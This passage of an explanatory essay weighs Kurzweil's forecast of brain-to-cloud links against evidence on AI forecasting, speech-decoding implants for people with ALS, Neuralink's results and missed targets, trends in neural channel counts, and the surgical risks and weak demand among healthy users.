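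Kurzweil was more modest about implants. He predicted that by 2019 retinal and neural implants would exist but few people would have them. He expected blind people to get more use from glasses that described their surroundings, and other implants mostly to help disabled people regain lost abilities. He also predicted that cochlear implants would be widely used. Luu hesitantly accepts the cochlear prediction but says it only continued a slow, steady rise that had begun before 1999. Armstrong's volunteers most often rated it "true", although many disagreed, probably because they interpreted "widely used" differently.

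These predictions were fairly accurate because they described patients using types of devices that already existed. They can't support the claim that healthy people will want implants.

The software Kurzweil predicted often arrived late. He expected translating telephones in the first years of the century. Luu says the technology was "basically hopeless" in 2010 and still gave comically bad results when he was writing. Other readers noted that translation apps people could use in ordinary conversation only arrived in the late 2010s. Kurzweil also predicted that in 2009 most people would create text by speaking instead of typing.

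Kurzweil also did badly when he predicted that software would replace what people were already doing. He expected that by 2019 computers would do most of the teaching, simulated salespeople would handle most business, and humans would not be allowed to drive unassisted on highways. These changes required new habits and laws as well as better software.

People could have held most meetings and classes online for years before 2019, but they generally preferred not to. When the pandemic forced them to in 2020, Kurzweil's predictions about remote teaching and meetings came true. The volunteers scoring his predictions had instructions to ignore the pandemic. This was right, because he had forecast that people would choose to live this way.

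Some readers think Kurzweil is ten years early, in which case most of his 2019 list should hold by 2029. Another possibility is that everything takes about twice as long as he expects, which would move the date to 2039. The two rules give quite different dates for the brain link, which he forecast in 1999 for the 2020s. Ten extra years would put it in the 2030s, while doubling the wait would put it around 2050. Neither rule can be right for everything, because some of his predictions may never come true.

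### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's most important prediction about software is still human-level AI by 2029. In 2010 Rennie reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought the date highly unrealistic. The date has since come to look much more plausible, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

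Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, included his own misses. In August 2025 he was more bullish than most, predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July.

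The experts' biggest miss was also in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years.

Like Kurzweil, Todd graded his own forecasts, but they were numbers with dates, so anyone can check the result. His "almost everyone" is a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 points. Superforecasters don't generally do worse than experts, either. Forecasting Research Institute's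 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and found them about equally accurate.

This is a reason to hold Kurzweil's boldness against him less, though it doesn't prove that human-level AI will arrive by 2029. Forecasters who follow the exponential trends in computing have recently predicted better than more cautious people, at least on what AI can do. Armstrong and colleagues took a similar view in 2014, advising readers to trust Kurzweil's model of computing more than his personal judgement.

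Most forecasters expected that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. Kurzweil has done worst on predictions that depended on biology or on people changing their habits. His forecast of a brain link depends on both, because the technology would have to work inside the body and healthy people would have to want it.

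## Implants that turn attempted speech into words

Brain links have come furthest in people who can no longer speak. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement, or a stroke in the brainstem can leave someone with a clear mind but no intelligible speech. An implant can pick up the brain's commands to the mouth and turn them into words. At a hearing of the German Ethics Council, Willett (2025), a neurosurgery professor at Stanford, described the progress from point-and-click typing at eight words a minute in 2017 to attempted handwriting in 2021 and attempted speech from 2023. The handwriting implant reached 18 words a minute, and the Stanford group's first speech implant reached 62.

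### From motor cortex to text

Speaking takes fast, coordinated movements of the tongue, lips, jaw and larynx, and the cortex goes on issuing the commands for them for years after the muscles have stopped responding. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) reports on T12, a woman with ALS who could make sounds but not intelligible words. She had four implanted arrays, each 3.2 millimetres square with 64 electrodes. Two were in area 6v, which helps control the face and mouth, and two were in Broca's area, which neurologists have long linked to producing speech. When T12 attempted single words from a list of 50, a simple program using one second of activity from area 6v identified the right word 94% of the time. The arrays in Broca's area gave almost no information, so the researchers stopped using them.

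To decode whole sentences, the software counts the spikes on each electrode and measures the strength of the signal in the same frequency band. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability of each of the 39 phonemes, or speech sounds, of American English.

Training this network is awkward because nobody can hear when the person attempts each sound. T12 read a sentence on a screen and then tried to say it, so the researchers knew the order of the phonemes but not their timing. They trained the network with connectionist temporal classification, which needs only the order. This method adds up the probabilities of all the possible timings of the correct sequence and adjusts the network to increase the total.

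A language model then helps select the sentence that best fits both the phoneme probabilities and the statistics of English. T12's model had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and estimated the probability of each word from the two before it. Suppose the user tries to say "bring me a glass", and the network gives "class" a score of 0.5 and "glass" 0.4. If the language model rates "glass" 20 times as likely as "class" after "me a", the combined scores are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for "class" and 0.4 × 20 = 8 for "glass", so "glass" appears on the screen. Text-to-speech software can then read the sentence aloud, in some systems in a voice modelled on old recordings of the user.

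### How much the language model contributes

T12's network got 19.7% of phonemes wrong before the language model corrected its output. If those errors fell at random, only about 42% of four-phoneme words would have no errors (0.803⁴). The finished system got about 76% of words right. On this rough estimate, the language model corrected more than half of the words with errors, though real errors probably cluster, which would leave more words intact.

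Willett and colleagues also ran the same brain recordings through a better language model, which cut the word error rate by more than a quarter, from 23.8% to 17.4%. Limiting T12 to 50 words brought the error rate down to 9.1%, although the network identified phonemes slightly less well in that test. Most of this advantage disappeared once the vocabulary reached about 1,000 words.

Later work shows the same pattern. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment that reduced errors by changing the language stage while keeping the brain decoder fixed. The best scores on the two public benchmarks for these decoders also depend on heavy language processing. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) describes entries that use a fine-tuned GPT model to merge the guesses of 10 or 29 separately trained decoders. According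 to *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026), both benchmarks come from just two people, T12 and a man known as T15, so rising scores may partly reflect a better fit to them.

Even so, the message comes from the brain. T12's network often produced sensible strings of phonemes without a language model, and the network's output is the language model's only information about what she meant. The language model chooses between candidates that sound alike, so it helps most with predictable sentences and least with an unusual name or an unexpected opinion.

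### Results from 2023 to 2026

Before 2023, speech implants worked only with tiny vocabularies. *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria*, a 2026 review, cites an early system that got 25.6% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 50. In 2023, Willett and colleagues had a similar error rate with a vocabulary of 125,000. That year, Sean Metzger and colleagues also used a grid of electrodes on the surface of the cortex in a participant with severe paralysis. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, another review, reports that their system produced a median of 78 words a minute and got about a quarter of words wrong. The system also spoke in a voice resembling the participant's own and animated a face on a screen, but its vocabulary was only 1,024 words.

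Accuracy improved sharply with participant T15, Casey Harrell, who has ALS. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons at the University of California, Davis, implanted 256 electrodes in his speech motor cortex. On the first day of use, after half an hour of training data, the system got 0.44% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the first live test because Harrell cried with joy when the right words appeared, and the researchers paused so that he and his family could celebrate. Within months the error rate was 2.5% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Harrell spoke at about half T12's speed, which may have made him easier to decode.

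The best results of 2026 also come from Harrell. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly two years of use. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of words right at 30.6 words a minute when he tried to speak aloud. When he only mouthed the words, which tired him less, it got 96.5% right at 49.7 words a minute.

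| Study | Person and electrodes | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | T12, 128 in area 6v | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | Participant with severe paralysis, surface grid | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | Harrell, 256 | 125,000 | 31.6 | 2.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, aloud | Harrell, 256 | 125,000 | 30.6 | Under 1% |
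| Card and colleagues, 2026, mouthed | Harrell, 256 | 125,000 | 49.7 | 3.5% |

### Everyday use

Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Before the implant, he had managed 6.8 words a minute through someone trained to understand his speech, or 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse.

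Harrell's implant was less accurate at home than in the tests. He rated every sentence himself, and 53.3% were completely right at the first attempt. He fixed another 12.9% on screen and called 26.1% "mostly correct", meaning at least about two-thirds of the words were right. One of these was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Because the language model tends to produce plausible English, its mistakes can be fluent, and a listener may not notice them. The 99% accuracy comes from the tests and the 56 words a minute from daily life, where he spoke faster, often strung several sentences together, and could say anything he liked.

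Harrell spent much less time keeping his decoder accurate than T12 did, who averaged 140 minutes of recording and training on each day of testing. His decoder updated itself in the background using sentences he had just spoken. After 19 months, more than 90% of the electrodes on each array could still pick up spikes. These results, though from only one man, weaken the usual complaint that implants inside the cortex need constant recalibration.

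The equipment is still far from a consumer product. Wires pass through Harrell's skin to sockets fixed to his skull, and four computers sit on a cart. His carers need about 20 minutes to set everything up. Paradromics (2026) has since announced that the first user of its fully implanted device, a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease, chose her own words, answered open questions and talked to her grandchildren by phone. Such a device may make sockets in the skull unnecessary.

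### More electrodes, fewer errors

Willett and colleagues tested how accuracy depends on the number of electrodes by retraining T12's decoder on recordings from only some of them. Each doubling multiplied the word error rate by about 0.57. As a formula, with n electrodes and a starting point of 128:

E(n) = E(128) × 0.57^log₂(n/128)

If the trend continued, T12's word error rate of 23.8% would fall to 13.6% with 256 electrodes, 7.7% with 512 and 4.4% with 1,024. The researchers had no data beyond 128 electrodes and warned that the trend might not hold.

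With 256 electrodes, Harrell's implant had a word error rate of 2.5% in 2024, much lower than the formula predicts. Card and colleagues thought the extra electrodes were probably important, but they also used a better language model, and Harrell spoke more slowly than T12. Electrode position also matters. T12's 128 electrodes in Broca's area contributed nothing, and Harrell's four arrays differed widely in how much they revealed about his speech.

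Card and colleagues concluded from Harrell's results that about 200 well-placed electrodes are enough for very accurate decoding. This undercuts the expectation that speech implants will keep improving as channel counts rise. Further gains would also matter less, since halving a 1% error rate corrects only one more word in 200, whereas halving a 20% rate makes conversation possible.

### Speaking without the text step

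Harrell's words appeared on the screen as he went. After he stopped speaking, the latest version of the system took a median of 1.8 seconds to finalize the sentence, and more than five seconds if the sentence had 20 words or more. This delay makes it hard to interrupt someone or answer quickly.

Researchers have tried to produce sound directly from brain activity. In *A Wireless Brain-Machine Interface for Real-Time Speech Synthesis* (2009), Guenther, Brumberg and colleagues had a paralysed volunteer control a synthesizer with a delay of at most 50 milliseconds, though he could produce only vowels. In 2025 Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues built a decoder for surface electrodes that generated speech in short pieces while the user was still attempting the sentence. Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues at Davis did the same with electrodes inside the cortex. Their decoder's delay was under 10 milliseconds,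 according to the review *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, so the user could hear the voice while speaking and adjust it. The decoder also captured the intended speed and intonation, and it stayed quiet when the user coughed or other people talked.

The disadvantage of producing a voice this quickly is that a language model has no finished sentence to correct. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) compares the two approaches on sentences that were not in the decoders' training data. The systems that used a 125,000-word language model had the lowest error rate, 22.9%, or 20.6% when a large language model re-ranked the candidates. Recordings of real speech had an error rate of 2.5% on the same test, so both approaches were still much less accurate than real speech with that participant's data.

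Davis has since narrowed the gap. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that a reanalysis raised the share of intelligible words to 94% for a 46-year-old man with ALS, and that a 58-year-old trained singer with the disease sang a musical scale. Outside experts still wanted to see tests in real time. Surface electrodes can also add body language. In *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, a participant controlled a full-body avatar with ten phrases and ten gestures. Tone and gesture carry meaning that words per minute doesn't measure, so the standard speed figures understate what these systems restore.

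### Compared with talking and typing

At about one bit per character, Harrell's everyday rate of 56 words a minute is 4.7 bits per second before correcting for errors. The mouthed test sentences come to about 4.0, counting only correct words. Metzger's participant reached about 4.8 on the same basis, though the small vocabulary makes that an overestimate.

Harrell's implant is roughly as fast as a competent typist (about 5 bits per second) and a little over a third as fast as a healthy speaker (about 12.5). It is about eight times as fast as anything he had before. Implants that decode attempted typing are slower. Mass General Brigham reports a top speed of 22 words a minute, or 1.8 bits per second, with 1.6% of words wrong.

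Harrell's 1.96 million words would take about 580 hours to say at his average speed, or some 15% of the time the system was running. He spent the rest listening, working at his computer or doing something else. A faster decoder would have shortened only the 580 hours he spent speaking.

### Words the user has already formed

T12's implant picked up instructions for moving the mouth, which the brain issues after it has chosen the words. Sounds made with similar mouth movements produced similar brain activity, and the decoder tended to confuse them. When Willett and colleagues compared the pattern of brain activity for consonants with measurements of a healthy speaker's tongue and lips, the correlation was 0.61.

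Inner speech is the silent voice in which people talk to themselves. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, found that it appears in the motor cortex in a pattern closely related to that of attempted speech. They decoded imagined sentences in real time, though less accurately than attempted ones. Decoding imagined speech could spare patients the effort of trying to move their mouths. To keep an implant from revealing private inner speech, the researchers tested safeguards, including a password that the user must imagine before decoding starts.

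Inner speech still consists of words. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* describes experiments in which people silently produced a single phoneme on cue. Beforehand, scalp electrodes picked up the kind of slow wave that precedes a planned movement, and the same wave appeared when people spoke the phoneme aloud. The paper concludes that inner speech is "a kind of action". A device that decodes inner speech can save the user from moving, but the user has already done the thinking that produced the sentence.

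A perfect speech implant would let a person say things faster or more privately, but it would not give them more to say. Speech implants also send nothing into the brain, so they provide only half of the two-way link that Kurzweil forecasts. Harrell reads his own sentences off a monitor, as anyone using dictation software does.

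## Neuralink and the step from patients to healthy users

Harrell's implant came out of a university trial for people who have lost their speech. Neuralink also operates only on patients, but Elon Musk, who co-founded the company in 2016, hopes to offer implants to anyone who wants one. He thinks people need a faster link to computers to keep up with AI. In *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*, the journalist Antonio Regalado describes the surgical chair Neuralink designed for what Musk imagines as a routine 30-minute procedure. The company's progress is therefore some of the best evidence on whether healthy people will link their brains to computers when Kurzweil says they will.

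Neuralink's implant, the N1, is a disc about 23 millimetres across and 8 thick, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. It contains chips, a rechargeable battery and a radio that sends data to a computer by Bluetooth. Threads thinner than a human hair carry 1,024 electrodes from the disc into the brain. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the first operation on a person, in Phoenix, Arizona, on 28 January 2024. A surgeon cut out a circular piece of skull, and a robot sewed the threads into the motor cortex. The disc replaces the missing bone, and the skin covers it.

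Unlike Harrell, a Neuralink user has no wires coming through the scalp and can work from bed with a laptop. This wireless, portable design is Neuralink's main advance. When the company released a video in 2021 of a monkey playing Pong with its mind, Regalado pointed out that a paralysed man named Matt Nagle had played the same game through a research implant in 2005.

### Threads that pulled out

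Before the implant, the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, used a tablet with a stick held in his mouth, which a carer had to put in place. In his first research session with the implant, he moved a cursor at 4.6 bits per second, which Neuralink called a world record. In the weeks after the surgery, some of the threads slipped out of his brain. His best daily speed, which had risen to about 8 bits per second, fell to around 2.

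Arbaugh said 85% of the threads had detached, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. In a 2024 interview published as *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman that 10% or 15% of the electrodes were working. That would be about 100 to 150 of the 1,024.

Neuralink's engineers recovered the speed with software. They made the recording program more sensitive to the combined signals of groups of neurons, and they improved the decoder and the on-screen controls. On day 133 Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second with 15% of his electrodes active, according to the fan site ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*

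Musk took this as a sign that the implant could become much faster. If so few electrodes could beat the record, he told Fridman, then many more should reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and "maybe if five years from now, we might be at a megabit". Going from 8 bits per second to a million in five years would take 17 doublings, or one every three and a half months.

Arbaugh's result suggests otherwise. With about 150 electrodes, he was nearly as fast as Neuralink's able-bodied engineers are with a mouse. By then he was probably limited by how quickly a person can find a target and decide to select it, which extra electrodes would not change. Later results fit this explanation. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that a participant called Nick passed 10 bits per second in his first week, and that several others have exceeded the 8 to 10 typical of a mouse user.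 These are excellent results for people who cannot move their hands, but they are close to a mouse user's speed and far below 100 bits per second.

Neuralink changed the surgery for its second participant, Alex, by reducing the brain's movement during the operation and leaving a smaller gap between the disc and the brain's surface. In its *PRIME Study Progress Update* on Alex, the company says it saw no threads retract. Yet only about 400 of the electrodes, or 39%, worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. A thread can stay in place and still have electrodes that pick up no useful signal.

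Participants have also typed at 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements on a keyboard. That is nearly twice the best speed Mass General Brigham reports for attempted typing, but slower than Harrell's everyday speed of 56 words a minute. At one bit per character, 40 words a minute is 3.3 bits per second. Neuralink's next goal, in a separate speech trial called VOICE, is 140 words a minute, which is about the speed of ordinary speech.

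### How many people have one

Neuralink's latest figure is "30+ participants", which it gave on 25 November 2026 when it announced its next trial (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Older totals still in circulation include those reported by Reuters, of 12 recipients in September 2025 and 21 people enrolled in trials in January 2026.

Neuralink has usually missed its targets, though not always by much. Virgin Radio Dubai's *Musk's brain implant company given human study approval* reports that Musk predicted at least four times from 2019 on that human trials were about to begin. The company did not apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) until early 2022. The agency rejected the application, partly over concerns about the lithium battery, but gave permission in May 2023.

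| Target | When the company set it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start human trials | Repeatedly from 2019 | First implant in January 2024 |
| Nine more implants in 2024 | Spring 2024 | Two more by January 2025 |
| 20 to 30 more in 2025 | January 2025 | 18 more by late January 2026 |
| High-volume production in 2026 | December 2025 | At least nine more people by late November |
| 3,000 electrodes in 2026 | June 2025 | The trial announced in November uses the N1, with 1,024 |

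The 2025 target that Fortune (2025) reported was nearly right. The 2026 target looks worse. Musk also promised "almost entirely automated" surgery in 2026, in a post quoted in Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*. But the company added people no faster than in 2025, unless "30+" means close to 40.

Neuralink has told investors it expects to implant 20,000 people a year by 2031 and take in at least $1 billion annually, according to Health Tech World's *Neuralink targets 20,000 brain chip patients by 2031* (2025). That implies about $50,000 a person. Starting from 18 implants in 2025, the company would have to double its yearly number about every seven months for six years. This isn't impossible, since some medical devices have spread quickly once regulators approved them, but Neuralink has no approved device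 to sell yet.

Companies other than Neuralink also have patients. Regalado wrote in 2021 that about 35 people had received a long-term implant for controlling a computer, 29 of them with arrays made by Blackrock Neurotech of Salt Lake City. Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) describes Neuralink as leading in funding and media attention but far behind firms that entered the market earlier.

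### From a thousand channels to a million

Cursor speed may have levelled off near that of a mouse, but Kurzweil wants a link to the whole neocortex, which would need far more contacts with the brain. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers recorded at once had doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. They predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Musacchio (2026) found in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* that the prediction had largely held, since laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands.

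The time needed to get from one number of channels to another is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

T = d × log₂(N_target / N_now)

Increasing the channel count from 1,000 to 1,000,000 takes about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024). At 7.4 years per doubling, a company that only kept up with the trend would reach a million channels in about 74 years, around 2100.

The trend may have quickened since 2011. Stevenson later revised the doubling time to 6 years. *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, used newer data and estimated 4.5 years with a statistical model that gives more weight to the largest and most recent recordings. A second model, which allowed the growth rate to increase, put the current doubling time at 3.6 years and projected a million neurons by 2045. Stevenson then redid the analysis and got 4.5 to 5.6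 years, depending on the assumptions. His lab's running tally, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives a doubling time of about 7 years.

| Doubling time | Basis | Years to a million channels | Date, starting from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 74 | 2100 |
| 6 years | Stevenson's later estimate | 60 | 2086 |
| 4.5 years | xcorr, steady growth | 45 | 2071 |
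| 2 years | Illustration | 20 | 2046 |
| 16 months | Kurzweil's figure for computing | 13 | About 2040 |
| 1 year | Illustration | 10 | 2036 |

Only the last row gives a date well within the 2030s, when Kurzweil expects people to connect their neocortex to the cloud. Even if channel counts grew as fast as he says computing does, they would not reach a million until just after that decade.

A million channels would also be few by Kurzweil's own model of the brain, in which the neocortex consists of 300 million modules. Going from 1,000 channels to one per module would take about 18 doublings, which is 18 years at one doubling a year and about 135 years at Stevenson and Kording's rate. He wants to reach only the upper levels of the neocortex, so he might need fewer channels, but he has not said how many.

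Neuralink plans to add electrodes faster than any of these rates. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the plan Neuralink presented in June 2025 calls for 3,000 electrodes in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and more than 25,000 in 2028, when the company would start to explore deep integration with AI. Later devices would have hundreds of thousands or millions of channels. Going from 1,024 electrodes in 2025 to 25,000 in 2028 would mean doubling the number about every eight months.

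Neuralink's history is a reason for doubt. Scientific American reported that the company presented arrays of up to 3,072 electrodes at its first public demonstration in 2019. That system connected to a computer through a USB port. The wireless version implanted in people has a third as many electrodes. In January 2026 Musk said a device with three times the capability would be ready later that year, which would bring Neuralink back to roughly its 2019 electrode count.

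### Why a channel is not a neuron

Stevenson and Kording counted neurons, while companies count channels or electrodes. Regalado uses the usual rule of thumb of one neuron per electrode, so 1,024 electrodes would record about a thousand neurons. In practice, an electrode may record several neurons or none. On dense research probes, where the contacts are micrometres apart, a single neuron's spike also shows up on several neighbouring contacts. Spike-sorting software has to compare the shapes of the spikes across contacts to work out which cell fired.

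Starting from the 150 or so working electrodes in Arbaugh's implant adds almost three doublings to the calculation of when implants will reach a million, or 20 years at the 2011 rate. Researchers also set most of the records in the historical data by recording from animals, sometimes in a single session, while an implant for people has to run on a battery, fit under the scalp and last for years.

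An implant can also have more electrodes than channels. The chip described in *A wireless subdural-contained brain-computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (2025) records from only 1,024 of its electrodes at a time, chosen by the user. It has 64 times as many electrodes as Neuralink's device, but both record the same number of channels at any moment, so comparing electrode counts alone would be misleading. Its designers got reliable recordings for up to two weeks in pigs and two months in monkeys.

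Still, a company can beat the historical trend. The trend comes from scattered laboratories that built equipment for their own experiments, and Stevenson and Kording did not present it as a law of nature. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars can borrow manufacturing methods that the chip industry has already paid to develop. It can also put several implants in one person, which Neuralink plans to do from 2027. Light-based recording has already grown faster than electrode recording. The xcorr post puts its doubling time at just under two years, because phone cameras and fibre-optic networks have made good sensors cheap. But light scatters in brain tissue, which makes it hard to use deep inside a brain.

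Heat is likely to be a harder limit than manufacturing. If each channel uses 50 microwatts, the ceiling for some research probes, a million channels would use 50 watts, while the whole brain runs on about 20. Engineers would have to cut the power per channel many times over before putting that many in a person's head. Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues review recent electrode designs in *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (2025) and conclude that recording nearly every neuron across a large volume of brain remains a significant challenge.

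### An implant in a healthy person by 2030

DJ Seo, Neuralink's president and co-founder, told a conference in Seoul in 2025 that in three or four years "someone who's otherwise healthy" would get the company's implant. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* gives the target date as 2030. One healthy volunteer would meet that target, but Kurzweil's forecast requires many people to buy the device because they want it, which is much harder to achieve.

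The FDA currently allows Neuralink to implant its device only in patients with severe neurological conditions. Shapiro's *Trial of brain-computer interface device for ALS now enrolling* explains that the FDA does this under an Investigational Device Exemption, which lets a company use an unapproved device in a trial to collect data on safety and effectiveness. Companies begin with an early feasibility study in a few people. Neuralink's LINK trial, announced in November 2026, is a pivotal trial, the later stage meant to supply the main evidence for approval. The company says it is the first pivotal trial in the United States for an implantable brain-computer interface.

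LINK will enrol people whom ALS has left severely paralysed. Neuralink has not said how many people it will enrol (Faisal, 2026, *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial*) or how long the trial will run (Silverman). The company took three and a half years to get from its first permission to this stage. When that permission came, Victor Krauthamer, a former FDA official, told Fortune (2023) that the rest of the path "usually takes years". If LINK and the FDA's review together take three years, an approved implant for ALS patients would arrive around the end of 2029.

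If the FDA approves Neuralink's implant for patients, a surgeon could legally implant it in a healthy person, because American doctors may use approved devices for purposes the FDA has not reviewed. Neuralink could not advertise it for that use. The company could also ask to run a trial in healthy volunteers before approval. Either route could lead to Seo's one healthy recipient by 2030 or soon after. China approved a commercial implant in 2026, so the first healthy user may not be an American. But approval for patients does not set a precedent for elective surgery, and IBTimes UK found no global rules for such surgery.

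A regulator would have to weigh the benefits of a device for healthy people against the danger of the operation. Jaimie Henderson, a Stanford neurosurgeon who has placed implants in research participants, told Regalado that small ones are "fairly low risk" and that the main hazard is a 3% to 5% chance of infection. At that rate, if 20,000 healthy people had the surgery each year, 600 to 1,000 of them would get an infection. A device sealed under the skin may cause fewer infections than the wired implants Henderson was used to, but Neuralink has too few participants to prove it. Even if none of 30 people had an infection, the true risk could be as high as 10%, since at that risk all 30 would still avoid infection about one time in 24. Showing that the risk is below 1% would take about 300 people without an infection.

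The risk also recurs if the device wears out. Paradromics, a competitor with an interest in saying so, argues that polymer threads like Neuralink's let in moisture and can break or come apart over the years. Arbaugh has had the N1 longer than anyone else, and he has had it for less than three years. If an implant lasts ten years, someone who gets one at 30 and wants to have one until 80 needs five operations. At a 4% risk each time, the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%.

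Neuralink plans to make the surgery gentler by pushing the threads straight through the dura instead of removing part of it. Synchron's route through a vein is gentler still. Synchron had FDA permission for an early feasibility study in 2021 (Fortune, 2021), two years before Neuralink got its own. But Paradromics estimates that devices in blood vessels reach only about a tenth of the speed of a computer mouse. A healthy person could take less risk with Synchron's device but would gain even less from it.

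### What a healthy person would gain

Henderson doubts that healthy users would get any benefit to weigh against the risk. He told Regalado that he could not see what today's interfaces would do for someone with a working body, and that his own team aims to restore lost functions rather than add superhuman ones.

There is also a physical reason to doubt that healthy users would benefit, and it doesn't show up in results from paralysed people. The N1 picks up the commands for moving the hand. In Arbaugh, who is paralysed, those commands no longer reach the muscles, so the decoder can use them freely. In a healthy person, they already move the hand, which could be holding a mouse. To gain anything extra from the implant, the user would have to learn to produce separate signals in the same area without moving, or without disturbing what the hand was doing.

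The best hint that an implant could help healthy users comes from Alex, who used to play shooting games with a mouth-operated joystick and could not move and aim at the same time. With the implant, he aims by thinking while he moves with the joystick. A healthy player with both hands busy might also want an additional control. But Alex's hands cannot hold a controller, so his case leaves open whether the implant could add to what working hands do. John Donoghue, one of the founders of the BrainGate research programme, told Regalado that a Google engineer and keen gamer had asked him whether an implant could provide a third thumb. Donoghue didn't want to operate on people to make them better at games.

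Philip Kennedy, who runs a company that develops neural implants, argued in *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the "moment of singularity"* (2014) that people should fit their brains with electrodes to stay ahead of AI. He thought that electrodes over the whole cortex could give people unlimited memory and calculation, but admitted that nobody knew how the brain would absorb so much information without being overwhelmed. He suggested leaving the information in the cloud and retrieving it "perhaps the same way we search" with Google, which a healthy person can already do with a phone.

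Public demand seems weak, although the evidence is old. In a 2016 Pew Research poll, 69% of Americans were very or somewhat worried about brain chips that would improve concentration or information processing. Florian Solzbacher, the president of Blackrock, told Regalado that no able-bodied person had requested an implant yet. Krishna Shenoy, a Stanford engineer who advised Neuralink, opposed consumer implants but thought they were coming. "Technologically, I see no barrier," he said, describing the device as "basically electrodes, chips, and a radio". That description fits a brain-controlled mouse, and Neuralink has since built one that works well.

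## Interfaces that need no surgery

Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, thinks few healthy people would have brain surgery just to use a computer faster. In *Tech predictions for 2027 and beyond* (Vogels, 2026), published on 24 November, he forecast that brain interfaces needing no surgery would be part of daily life by the end of the decade.

He cites a February 2024 YouGov survey that asked adults in 17 countries whether they would consider having a computer chip implanted in their brain. One in five said they would. The share was 11% in the United States and Britain and highest in India, at 38%, although Inside BCI's *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels predicts non-invasive brain interfaces in daily life* (2026) notes that the Indian sample was urban. When Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2021 about a chip that would help them process information, 20% wanted one and 78% did not.

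Neuralink could run a good business on patients alone, but Kurzweil's forecast is about ordinary people. For it to come true, either many of them will have to change their minds about surgery, or the brain's connection to the internet will have to work without it.

### What gets through the skull

A neuron's electrical field fades quickly with distance. An electrode inside the cortex sits within about a tenth of a millimetre of the cells it records, while one on the scalp is 15 to 20 millimetres away. EEG therefore misses single spikes. It picks up only the slower currents at the synapses, and only when many thousands of neighbouring cells, lined up in the same direction, respond together, because their fields cancel if they are out of step.

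The skull also blurs the signal, which is partly why EEG's resolution is only about 10 millimetres. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons in a sheet of roughly 200,000 square millimetres, or about 80,000 per square millimetre. One EEG reading therefore blends signals from a patch of about 8 million neurons. Adding electrodes helps only a little, because neighbouring ones record nearly the same mixture.

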